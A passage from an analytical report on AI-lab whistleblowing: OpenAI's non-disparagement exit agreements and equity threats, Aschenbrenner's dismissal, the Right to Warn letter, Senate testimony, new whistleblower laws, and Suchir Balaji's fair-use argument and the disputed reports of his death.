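Sceptics rejected the premise that Leike and OpenAI shared. Axios summarised their objections: OpenAI had never clearly defined AGI, larger models might never lead to it, and doomsday talk flatters researchers by making their work seem immensely powerful. The last objection attacks researchers' motives without addressing their argument. The doubts about AGI are more serious, and if they are right, Leike's warning is much less urgent. But his complaint about resources would still hold, because he was accusing OpenAI of failing to act on its own stated beliefs. The company had told potential recruits that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction.

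### How the exit papers worked

Piper's first article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), offered the agreement that OpenAI gave to people who left as a reason why so few former employees had said anything. Piper had seen the agreement.

OpenAI's staff often received most of their expected pay in equity, which the company called units. Under the documents governing the units, employees who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose even their vested units. Staff tended to assume that vested units were theirs to keep, like salary already paid. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past grievances, so a new employee who noticed the requirement would have had little reason to worry.

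Employees learned when they left that the release also included a non-disparagement clause with no end date and forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed. In return, they kept the vested units they already owned.

The secrecy clause made the contract's other terms more effective. Former employees who had signed could not explain their silence, so outsiders were free to assume they had no complaints. Current employees could not easily learn from former colleagues what terms they would face on leaving. The clause also made praise less informative, because people who knew about it could reasonably wonder whether a departing employee who spoke well of OpenAI had been free to criticize it. Sutskever's warm farewell may have been entirely sincere, and there is no public evidence that the contract influenced it.

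In two cases that Piper examined, the papers expired after seven days, although the underlying rules allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". A week left very little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk millions of dollars, and most people signed.

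One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him papers with a different threat, that he would keep his units but could not sell them in future tender offers. Units he could never sell might be worth very little to him, yet OpenAI could still truthfully say it had not taken them away.

### What Altman knew

OpenAI did not reply to Piper before she published. Afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

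That Saturday, the same day as his note with Brockman, Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it and called the affair one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" as head of the company. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

OpenAI had never carried out its threat to cancel equity, but the employees who signed had still given up their right to criticise the company because they believed it might.

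Piper tested Altman's claim of ignorance in a second article on 22 May, using hundreds of pages of documents that former employees and other sources had given her. Vox published the most important ones, including termination agreements, company emails and the incorporation papers of the entity that held employees' equity. Under the incorporation papers, anyone who failed to sign a release within 60 days lost their vested units. The company could also, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested equity of any employee it dismissed, and choose who could sell in a tender offer. Altman had signed these papers on 10 April 2023.

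Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, who had run the personnel department, had signed the letter telling leavers that they had to sign a release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Kwon told staff that the provision dated back to 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before.

Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman "did know". His signature makes his denial harder to believe but does not disprove it. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and no published email shows anyone explaining the clause to him. But when Piper asked how the terms could have got into the papers without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. The documents establish that he had formally approved the company's power to cancel equity, but not whether he understood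 how his staff were using it.

Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday OpenAI wrote to former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. NBC Los Angeles quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* called the episode the most embarrassing scandal Altman had faced as chief executive.

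OpenAI's retreat was only partial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing a majority of former employees, and OpenAI made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. The company also made no firm commitment on tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others and that the company did not expect this to change.

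### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022. When he left in April 2024, he declined to sign the exit agreement, and he said so publicly before Piper's first article. He found his equity hard to value but estimated that it made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Time put the equity at about $2 million, close to other published estimates. Asked online about his decision, he said he was not sure the sacrifice was worth it, but that he had wanted to remain free to criticise the company.

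He still could not speak completely freely, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined. This mattered in June, when he helped organise the Right to Warn letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed, and suggested the signatories' agreements with the company as one possible reason. That explanation is plausible, but it does not add evidence to a thin allegation.

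OpenAI's letter of 23 May let Kokotajlo keep the units he had expected to lose. His refusal to sign had given reporters the named former employee they badly needed to confirm that leavers had to choose between staying silent and risking their units.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal and his fund

In the same month that Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, alleging that he had leaked information.

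Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, particularly Chinese ones, and that the personnel department gave him a warning after he shared it with the board. According to him, the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also says OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denies that the two were connected.

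The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in the spring of 2023 and that the company had kept this private. The report made Aschenbrenner's concern about security look more reasonable, but it could not show why OpenAI fired him, because a company can have poor security and also fire someone for a real breach of confidentiality. An outsider would want to see the memo, the brainstorming document and the records of the dismissal before deciding between the two accounts, and none of these became public in the way the exit papers did.

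Google had also cited confidentiality when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell and Blake Lemoine. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, but accusing someone of breaching confidentiality is convenient for an employer, because the evidence of whether the breach was serious is often what the employer says it must keep secret.

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 AI systems would be able to do AI research themselves. Hundreds of millions of them, he wrote, could then make a decade of progress in less than a year and produce superintelligence that might get out of control. He urged the United States to protect the technology from China and other rivals. The essay brought him far more attention than his dismissal had, and he came to be seen as a geopolitical forecaster rather than a fired employee with a grievance.

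He then started a hedge fund named after the essay and invested in companies involved in AI. The fund managed about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026. It had bought AI infrastructure investments partly with borrowed money, so when they fell sharply that month, it lost about $35 billion and had to sell all its publicly traded shares.

The fund gave people a new way to judge his warnings. In October 2025 Fortune described him in a headline as having turned "a viral AI prophecy into profit", and after the crash, headlines focused on the lost billions. His investments were good evidence that he believed AI would advance quickly, but much weaker evidence that he believed it was dangerous, since someone who expected a safe boom would have bought similar shares. They also gave him a financial interest in persuading others that the boom was coming, which is a legitimate reason to examine his forecasts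 carefully, although he wrote the essay before he opened the fund.

The fund's losses showed that he had taken on too much risk for a fall in share prices. Its results in July 2026 could not confirm or refute his forecast about automated research, which concerned 2027, or his memo, which concerned OpenAI's defences in 2023 and 2024.

### Why OpenAI gave way on the contract

OpenAI may have responded differently to the two complaints because the contract story was about fairness and outsiders could check it, while Leike's complaint was about a culture they could not inspect. The comparison is unusually good because both complaints were about the same company and appeared on the same day, and the same chief executive answered both the next day.

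The sequence of events supports the view that OpenAI responded because the claims could be checked. Kokotajlo had said publicly that he had given up equity to avoid signing, and OpenAI had announced no change. Altman first apologised only after a reporter had seen the agreement, but before the public could read the documents. The company wrote to former employees the day after Vox published them. Presumably it was enough that OpenAI knew the documents existed and that former employees had copies, because anyone with a copy could have disproved a denial by publishing it.

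The appeal to fairness also helped, because people do not need a view about superintelligence to object when an employer threatens to reclaim pay. A sceptic who thought Leike's fears absurd could still be outraged by the contract, and so could an OpenAI engineer who wanted to release products faster but would face the same terms on leaving. The news caused an uproar inside the company. In his thread, by contrast, Leike asked staff to change their employer's priorities, which many of them may have liked.

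But the explanation leaves out the expense of resolving each complaint. OpenAI could, at almost no expense, delete a clause it said it had never enforced, and this may have reduced its legal risk. One California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". To satisfy Leike, OpenAI would have had to move scarce computing power and researchers away from products while it competed with Google and depended on investors for billions of dollars. A company that cared only about expense would have responded to both complaints much as OpenAI did.

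The details of each complaint help to separate these explanations. Part of Leike's complaint was checkable in principle, because OpenAI had promised a definite share of its computing power and knew how much it had delivered. But it gave no figure, and outsiders had no document they could use to force it to. This suggests that a checkable claim puts pressure on a company only when someone outside holds the evidence. In the contract dispute, OpenAI was least forthcoming about tender offers, where a firm promise would have meant giving up a valuable power over former employees. So what OpenAI stood to lose affected its response even when the documents were public.

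OpenAI was also dealing with other embarrassments that week, including complaints that GPT-4o's voice sounded too much like the actress Scarlett Johansson's, and its leaders may have been anxious to end at least one of them. With only two complaints to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The evidence best fits a combination: former employees had proof, current employees had a personal stake, and the remedy was easy to carry out.

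Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, and in June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In August Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of AI had left in the preceding months. The count came from a critic of the company, and people change jobs for many reasons. Axios had suggested in May that the resignations might be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of moving fast. If Kokotajlo's count was right, many of the people best placed to continue Leike's argument inside the company had left.

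## The Right to Warn letter, testimony to the US Senate and new legal protections

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. The signatories wanted commitments from the whole industry. OpenAI had changed its own contracts, but Lawfare pointed out that the law still allowed any lab to propose similar ones.

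### Four requests and thirteen signatures

The signatories asked companies to drop any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and to stop using vested equity to punish such criticism. They also wanted a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Finally, they asked companies to let employees criticise them publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.

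The remaining request, which caused most of the argument, was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees would have to try it first, but until then they should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The letter said that some signatories feared retaliation, given what had happened to others in the industry. Jacob Hilton, who signed by name after leaving OpenAI, explained that a company could still fire an employee for breaching confidentiality and sue for damages, even though OpenAI had dropped its threat to employees' equity.

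Some of the pressure is informal. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said that labs can become less keen to work with a critic or can make life harder for the critic's colleagues. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, includes her remarks and Hilton's.

Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter openly while working at Google DeepMind. He said he had nothing to warn about there or at Anthropic, his former employer, and had signed partly to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. He still works at DeepMind and leads a research team. His experience is mildly reassuring to other employees, but he had accused nobody at the company.

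The senior scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Hinton and Bengio had shared computing's Turing Award, and Russell, a professor at Berkeley, called the letter "quite brave and effective". All three could vouch for the seriousness of the risks, but not for what had happened inside OpenAI.

### The companies' replies and the sceptics' objections

OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokeswoman also pointed to a new safety committee and an anonymous staff hotline that had opened in April. The hotline partly met the signatories' request for an anonymous process, but they had also asked for a route to regulators and outside experts. Tom's Guide reported that Google declined to comment.

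Casey Newton of Platformer objected that the group had disclosed very little. The one specific complaint he found in the New York Times article about the letter was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Newton sympathised with people who warn of problems early, but complained that letters like this one did not connect the fears they described to particular products and decisions. In CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a critic at Northwestern University wanted the former employees to speak out immediately instead of asking for protection first. The critic conceded that they might lose everything, but said they could write books.

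The signatories answered that their confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. Hilton gave an example of what the public might be missing. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was thorough, but if the staff applying it had too little time to do the tests properly, they could complain only to OpenAI. Lessig compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools, which people install before there is a fire.

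That is a good defence of the requests, which would make sense even if every lab were behaving well. It does not support Kokotajlo's stronger claim to the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI, and Newton was right to ask for evidence of recklessness. The Northwestern critic's advice would produce few disclosures, because most people will not risk everything they own to make one.

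Other doubts concerned who had signed the letter. The thirteen signatories were a small fraction of the two companies' workforces, and a sceptic could suspect that they all came from one small ideological circle. Newton expected readers to judge the letter by what they already thought of the AI safety movement. Hilton wrote that the issues were not "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm" and hoped for support from fairness researchers and open-source developers as well as people worried about catastrophe.

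A shared ideology could lead a group to exaggerate a danger, so it makes sense to have someone independent examine what its members report, but this doesn't justify letting their employers punish them for reporting it. The requests would have protected an engineer worried about racial bias just as much as one worried about extinction.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, made the most substantial objection. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection had to exist, but thought this letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, including some he considered dangerous. He wrote that lab leaders had long let their staff talk publicly about AI catastrophe on the single condition that they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to break that condition, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them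 to meetings.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into discussions of product launches knowing that she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing objections raised inside the company, and Achiam's main worry was about people taking secrets outside. Saunders and Ziegler answered that worry by saying the aim was to get companies to create a confidential procedure that people would actually use. thezvi added that companies probably wouldn't create one unless they faced consequences for not doing so.

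In calling the request "carte blanche", Achiam overlooks the requirement to try an adequate internal process first. But the letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and in practice that would often be the employee with the grievance. thezvi supported the other requests but thought this one went too far. He would have preferred a regulator who could receive secrets in confidence, so that an employee could raise an alarm without publishing anything. Most of Achiam's objection would then no longer apply.

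Signing did not make the group unemployable, at least. Saunders and Ziegler both now work at Anthropic.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 another group of insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, that staff who wanted to talk to the authorities were being silenced. SEC rules forbid agreements that discourage people from reporting to the agency, so silencing staff might be illegal even if building a dangerous AI system might not be.

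ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter sent to the SEC's chair on 1 July on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The letter referred to a formal complaint already filed and asked the agency to enforce its rules against OpenAI. According to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm KKC, the Washington Post broke the story on 13 July after getting the complaint from a source in Congress. The press release called the agreements illegal as if a court had already ruled. ABC News more carefully reported that the whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether they were illegal.

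The complaint was a factual disclosure that the SEC could assess by reading the contracts. That also limited what the complaint could achieve, since the SEC could have fined OpenAI over the contracts without examining the safety of its models.

Politicians of both parties responded quickly. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said the agreements appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, and his office gave the press a copy of the letter. Five senators wrote to Altman that month about the contracts and OpenAI's safety commitments. In August Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new ones by the 15th. Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, also wrote to Altman, citing the New York Times report on the open letter.

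The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint, according to AIWI. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC. In a preliminary evaluation, AIWI found significant problems with the policy. For example, the policy's promises against retaliation might not be legally binding, and it did not clearly separate the reporting process from the company's executives, lawyers and personnel department.

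### Four insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Four witnesses testified under oath: Saunders; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

The most alarming factual claim came from Saunders (2024), who told the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see OpenAI's security records, but it is consistent with Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak security and the later report that a hacker had entered the company's messaging system in 2023. Saunders also took a legal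 risk by making the claim, because lying to Congress is a crime.

Toner's example concerned the deployment safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up jointly to review launches. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), she said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. This appears to be the incident behind the allegation that Newton had found thin in June. Toner's testimony added the place, a rough number of users and the name of the board. She was citing press reports and said that she had confidentiality obligations, so her testimony was not fully independent confirmation.

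Harris said that he had worked on two safety teams at Meta between 2018 and 2023 and that neither still existed. This claim is easy to check, but as with OpenAI's Superalignment team, the closure of a team does not prove that the company has stopped the work. He also told the senators about a joke that he said circulated in at least two of the largest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies and each company only has to avoid being the slowest.

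Mitchell's central claim was that developers have no mature science of how the data they put into a model affects what comes out. She compared this to baking without recipes or any understanding of what each ingredient does. Mitchell (2024) put this gap first in her written testimony, *Oversight of AI*, ahead of weak testing and a lack of foresight. Her claim didn't depend on inside knowledge, so any specialist could dispute it by pointing to research that fills the gap.

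Mitchell had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper about present harms, while Saunders feared that AGI might escape human control. Both nevertheless wanted companies to disclose more about their systems, and they joined Toner in asking for stronger protection for whistleblowers. Saunders told the senators that the witnesses had different concerns but could find "common ground". Their agreement weakens the suspicion that only a small ideological circle wanted such protection.

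The senators were welcoming. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, called the witnesses experts "of conscience and conviction". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a "very significant financial interest" in their optimistic predictions, and that these witnesses did not have quite the same interest. His argument about motive helped the insiders and was a fair reason to hear them, but a hostile senator could have used the same kind of argument against Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman.

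Hawley then read out Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. When he asked if OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast AI advanced. Toner passed up an easy chance to accuse Altman of misleading Congress, which makes her other criticisms more credible. She was blunter about the industry as a whole in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), writing that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work staff could fit in.

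Senators also used the hearing to promote their own plans. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licensing AI developers, and Amy Klobuchar asked about payment for journalists and faked election videos. John Kennedy said the American people did not understand what the witnesses were talking about, and "many times, neither do I". *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account from Princeton CITP, says the many analogies helped.

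Trade publications focused on different parts of the hearing. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) quoted Saunders on OpenAI's security, while TechTarget named AGI and the lack of AI policy as the insiders' main concerns. Luskin's *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) discussed legal protection for a whistleblowing website. Each gave a fair account of part of the hearing, but someone who read only one would have had a different idea of what the insiders wanted Congress to do first, depending on which one it was.

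Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The September witnesses also came from that industry, but they no longer worked for the companies they described.

### Protection in California, Congress and the European Union

Companies can withdraw voluntary promises, and many have never made any. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder said the company was removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements and would not enforce the old ones. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index later rated companies on whether they had said that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements could not block safety reports. According to AIWI's summary of the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google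 each scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero.

Legislators have meanwhile created some enforceable rights.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work |
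| Former employees | Not mentioned in the definition | Covered | Covered |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | A security lapse that could allow theft of AI technology, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the Act |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal regulators or law enforcement, Congress, or a manager | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public |
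| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in early November 2026 | AI Office channel open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since August 2026 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The bill drew on a report by experts he had convened, and AIWI notes that it referred to the Right to Warn group's demands. The letter therefore had some influence, although SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, already contained whistleblower protections.

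SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe in the danger she reports, even if she turns out to be wrong. If she can show that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished her anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating before the case is over. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, similar to part of what the Right to Warn signatories requested.

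SB 53's thresholds are high, however. A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, an evaluator expects cyberattacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The law covers her job, but the danger she reports would be too small to qualify unless many people were also likely to be hurt.

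SB 53 helps more with the problem Hilton described in 2024, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that skips the tests it promised breaks the law, and an older law, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, applies to reports of the breach. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore be protected when reporting it, even though SB 53's own whistleblower clause does not cover her.

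Former employees are in a weaker position in California. Someone fired for making a report could presumably still sue. But SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not mention people who have left, so a researcher who first contacts the attorney general after resigning cannot be sure the law protects them.

Grassley's federal bill would close that gap. He introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and House members introduced a companion bill. It would make contracts unenforceable where they restrict protected reports, let employees take their cases to federal court instead of private arbitration, and award double back pay. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

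The EU applies its general whistleblower directive of 2019 to the AI Act. The directive protects only people who report a breach of the law, but developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting a serious danger can be a breach. It also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers comparable protection for going public. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office in Brussels, but European law probably wouldn't help her if her employer in California dismissed her for it.

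Outsiders have little way of knowing whether anyone has used the new protections. Reports to the AI Office and to California's attorney general are confidential, and an internal complaint that succeeds may never become public. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives from covered employees. Until then, the public will learn of a report only if the employee or the company reveals it, or if the two go to court.

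## Suchir Balaji: a copyright disclosure overtaken by speculation about a death

Suchir Balaji's complaint against OpenAI concerned copyright rather than catastrophic risk, but he matters to the history of AI safety warnings because the press and public treat him as the best-known OpenAI whistleblower. In October 2024, two months after leaving the company, he told the New York Times that OpenAI had broken the law by training ChatGPT on other people's work. Police found him dead in his San Francisco apartment the following month, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, but his parents allege that he was murdered.

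### The argument about fair use

Balaji spent almost four years at OpenAI. According to The New York Times' *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law*, he helped gather the internet data behind ChatGPT and assumed that the company could use any of it. He considered the work research, and PetaPixel's *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company’s Data Scraping Practices* (2024) quotes him as saying that a research project can generally "train on any data". He changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In a passage that Currier (2024) reposted, the newspaper wrote that Balaji saw "more immediate" threats. He said chatbots were destroying the commercial viability of the people, businesses and websites whose data had been used to train them.

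Balaji published his legal reasoning on his website in *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024). Fair use in American copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user takes, and the effect on the market for it. Balaji thought the purpose and the market effect usually mattered most.

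As evidence of market harm, Balaji cited a study that found that visits to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12 per cent after ChatGPT came out. He acknowledged that the study found no similar fall at Reddit. He also noted that OpenAI had signed licensing deals for some of its data. If owners can sell permission to train on their work, a company that trains without paying deprives them of income.

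Balaji contrasted ChatGPT with a book critic. A harsh review may quote a book and hurt its sales, but people don't read the review as a replacement for the book. Someone who gets a programming answer from ChatGPT, however, no longer needs the Stack Overflow page that answers the same question.

His treatment of the amount taken was more original. ChatGPT rarely repeats its training text word for word, so a defender could say that it takes almost nothing. Balaji replied that copyright protects an author's choices as well as the exact words, and he tried to measure those choices with entropy, which is the unpredictability of text in bits per character. If H(text) is the entropy of the training text and H(output) that of the trained model's answers, his estimate of the share taken from the training data was at least

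1 − H(output) / H(text).

If English text has an entropy of 0.95 bits per character, a figure Balaji used, and an answer has 0.19, the share is at least 80 per cent. He estimated 73 to 94 per cent for a few sample ChatGPT answers.

The formula assumes that, across all the training data a model might have had, its answers would vary at least as much as the original text. Balaji conceded that OpenAI's use of human feedback to refine ChatGPT might break this assumption and make his figures too high. He also did not resolve the difficulty that a high percentage does not show how much protected expression an answer contains. ChatGPT's answer to a question about the capital of France, for example, is almost perfectly predictable because only one answer is right, and nobody owns that fact. Balaji called the analysis "pretty rough" and needed only to show that the amount was more than trivial. He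 concluded that none of the four factors seemed to favour OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that it trained its models on publicly available data and that fair use and related international principles allowed this. The company answered the claim without attacking Balaji. But the data's public availability settles little, because a newspaper article that anyone can read may still be under copyright.

Commentators disagreed about the essay. Bernoff, in *Suchir Balaji asks*, wrote that Balaji had "done the homework". In *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025), Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, called it the work of "a really smart non-lawyer" without a thorough understanding of the subject. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training of a language model on copyrighted works was fair use. Copyhype's *Not That Kind of Transformation*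 (2025) objected that the judge had confused impressive technology with transformative use under copyright law. Lee (2025), a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that the question had divided federal judges. The Anthropic ruling counts against Balaji's conclusion, but it did not decide the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, which was still unresolved in April 2026.

Balaji revealed no inside information, and Garfinkle and Schwartz report that some people object to calling him a whistleblower for that reason. He did accuse his employer of breaking the law, which most AI safety critics do not, but he took the accusation to a newspaper. eDiscovery Today (2024) remarked that the newspaper was suing OpenAI for billions of dollars. The lawsuit was a good reason to read the newspaper's article critically, but a poor reason to ignore Balaji's essay, which anyone could check.

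### The official finding and the parents' objections

Police entered Balaji's apartment on 26 November 2024 after his mother reported that she could not reach him. The San Jose Mercury News first reported his death in mid-December. Fortune (2024) reported that the medical examiner had ruled the death a suicide and that police said they had found no evidence of foul play. OpenAI said it was "devastated".

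His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, rejected the ruling. Their son had sounded normal when he last spoke to his father, and he left no note. Two forensic consultants hired by the family also questioned the physical evidence. One had performed a private autopsy, while the other worked from photographs and had not visited the apartment. "We believe that it was a homicide," the family's lawyer told KQED.

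On 31 January 2025 the parents sued San Francisco. KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death* reports that this was a public-records case, in which they wanted the city to release its documents and did not ask the court to decide how their son had died.

The police and the medical examiner responded on 14 February with a joint letter and a 13-page report. *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) reported that the medical examiner had found no evidence for any conclusion other than suicide. The police, who said they had investigated independently, found insufficient evidence of homicide. There were no signs of forced entry, and the only door was locked from the inside. The city closed the investigation, and the parents later dropped their suit.

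The official finding is the best-supported account. A normal phone call and the absence of a note are weak evidence against it, because people who die by suicide often show no obvious signs beforehand and most leave no note. The complaint that the police did too little is more reasonable, though a hurried or badly explained investigation can still reach the right answer. Two of Balaji's friends, who had no opinion about what had happened, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that they wanted a more thorough investigation, and one said the police had never called.

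None of the official findings explains why Balaji died. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so his death is not evidence of how speaking out affects people.

By late May 2026 the official conclusion had not changed, and no authority had linked Balaji's death to his criticism of OpenAI, according to NRI Pulse's *Parents Intensify Fight Over OpenAI Whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s Death* (2026). His parents' immediate goal was for the city to reclassify the death as "undetermined", which would require much less evidence than a finding of murder.

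### How the murder allegation spread

On 29 December 2024 Ramarao wrote on X that her son had been murdered and demanded an FBI investigation. The post received nearly 3 million views, and Elon Musk replied, "This doesn't seem like a suicide." Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, and now runs a competitor.

In January Ramarao gave a 66-minute interview to Tucker Carlson, the conservative broadcaster, in which she called her son a martyr. The same day, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, backed her call for an FBI investigation. Garfinkle and Schwartz think a text message that Carlson sent Khanna during the interview probably prompted his support. A left-wing member of San Francisco's governing board offered the family help, and somebody launched a cryptocurrency token in Balaji's name.

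The authorities had published very little at that point. Subramaniam Vincent, a specialist in media ethics quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Fuels ‘Conspiracy Theory’ Boosted by Elon Musk*, pointed to the family's frustration with the police department's silence. SFist's *Family of OpenAI Whistleblower Sues SFPD, Demands Access to Investigation Records* (2025) called doubt about the death the city's unofficial favourite conspiracy theory, but added that it "might be well-placed". This looks like an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. A congressman's concern made the story more respectable, which gave others a reason to report it, although the evidence had hardly changed.

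The medical examiner's report stopped only some of the speculation. Silverman (2026), in *The Death of an AI Whistleblower*, found that Democratic politicians seemed to lose interest once the police closed the case, while right-wing podcasters continued to pursue it. In September 2025 Carlson interviewed Altman and told him that the death was "definitely murder". Altman offered sympathy to the family. Silverman thought he looked evasive, but an innocent executive would also look uncomfortable if an interviewer raised a murder allegation on camera. Clips of the exchange spread widely on right-wing social networks. Musk then posted "He was murdered" without adding any evidence.

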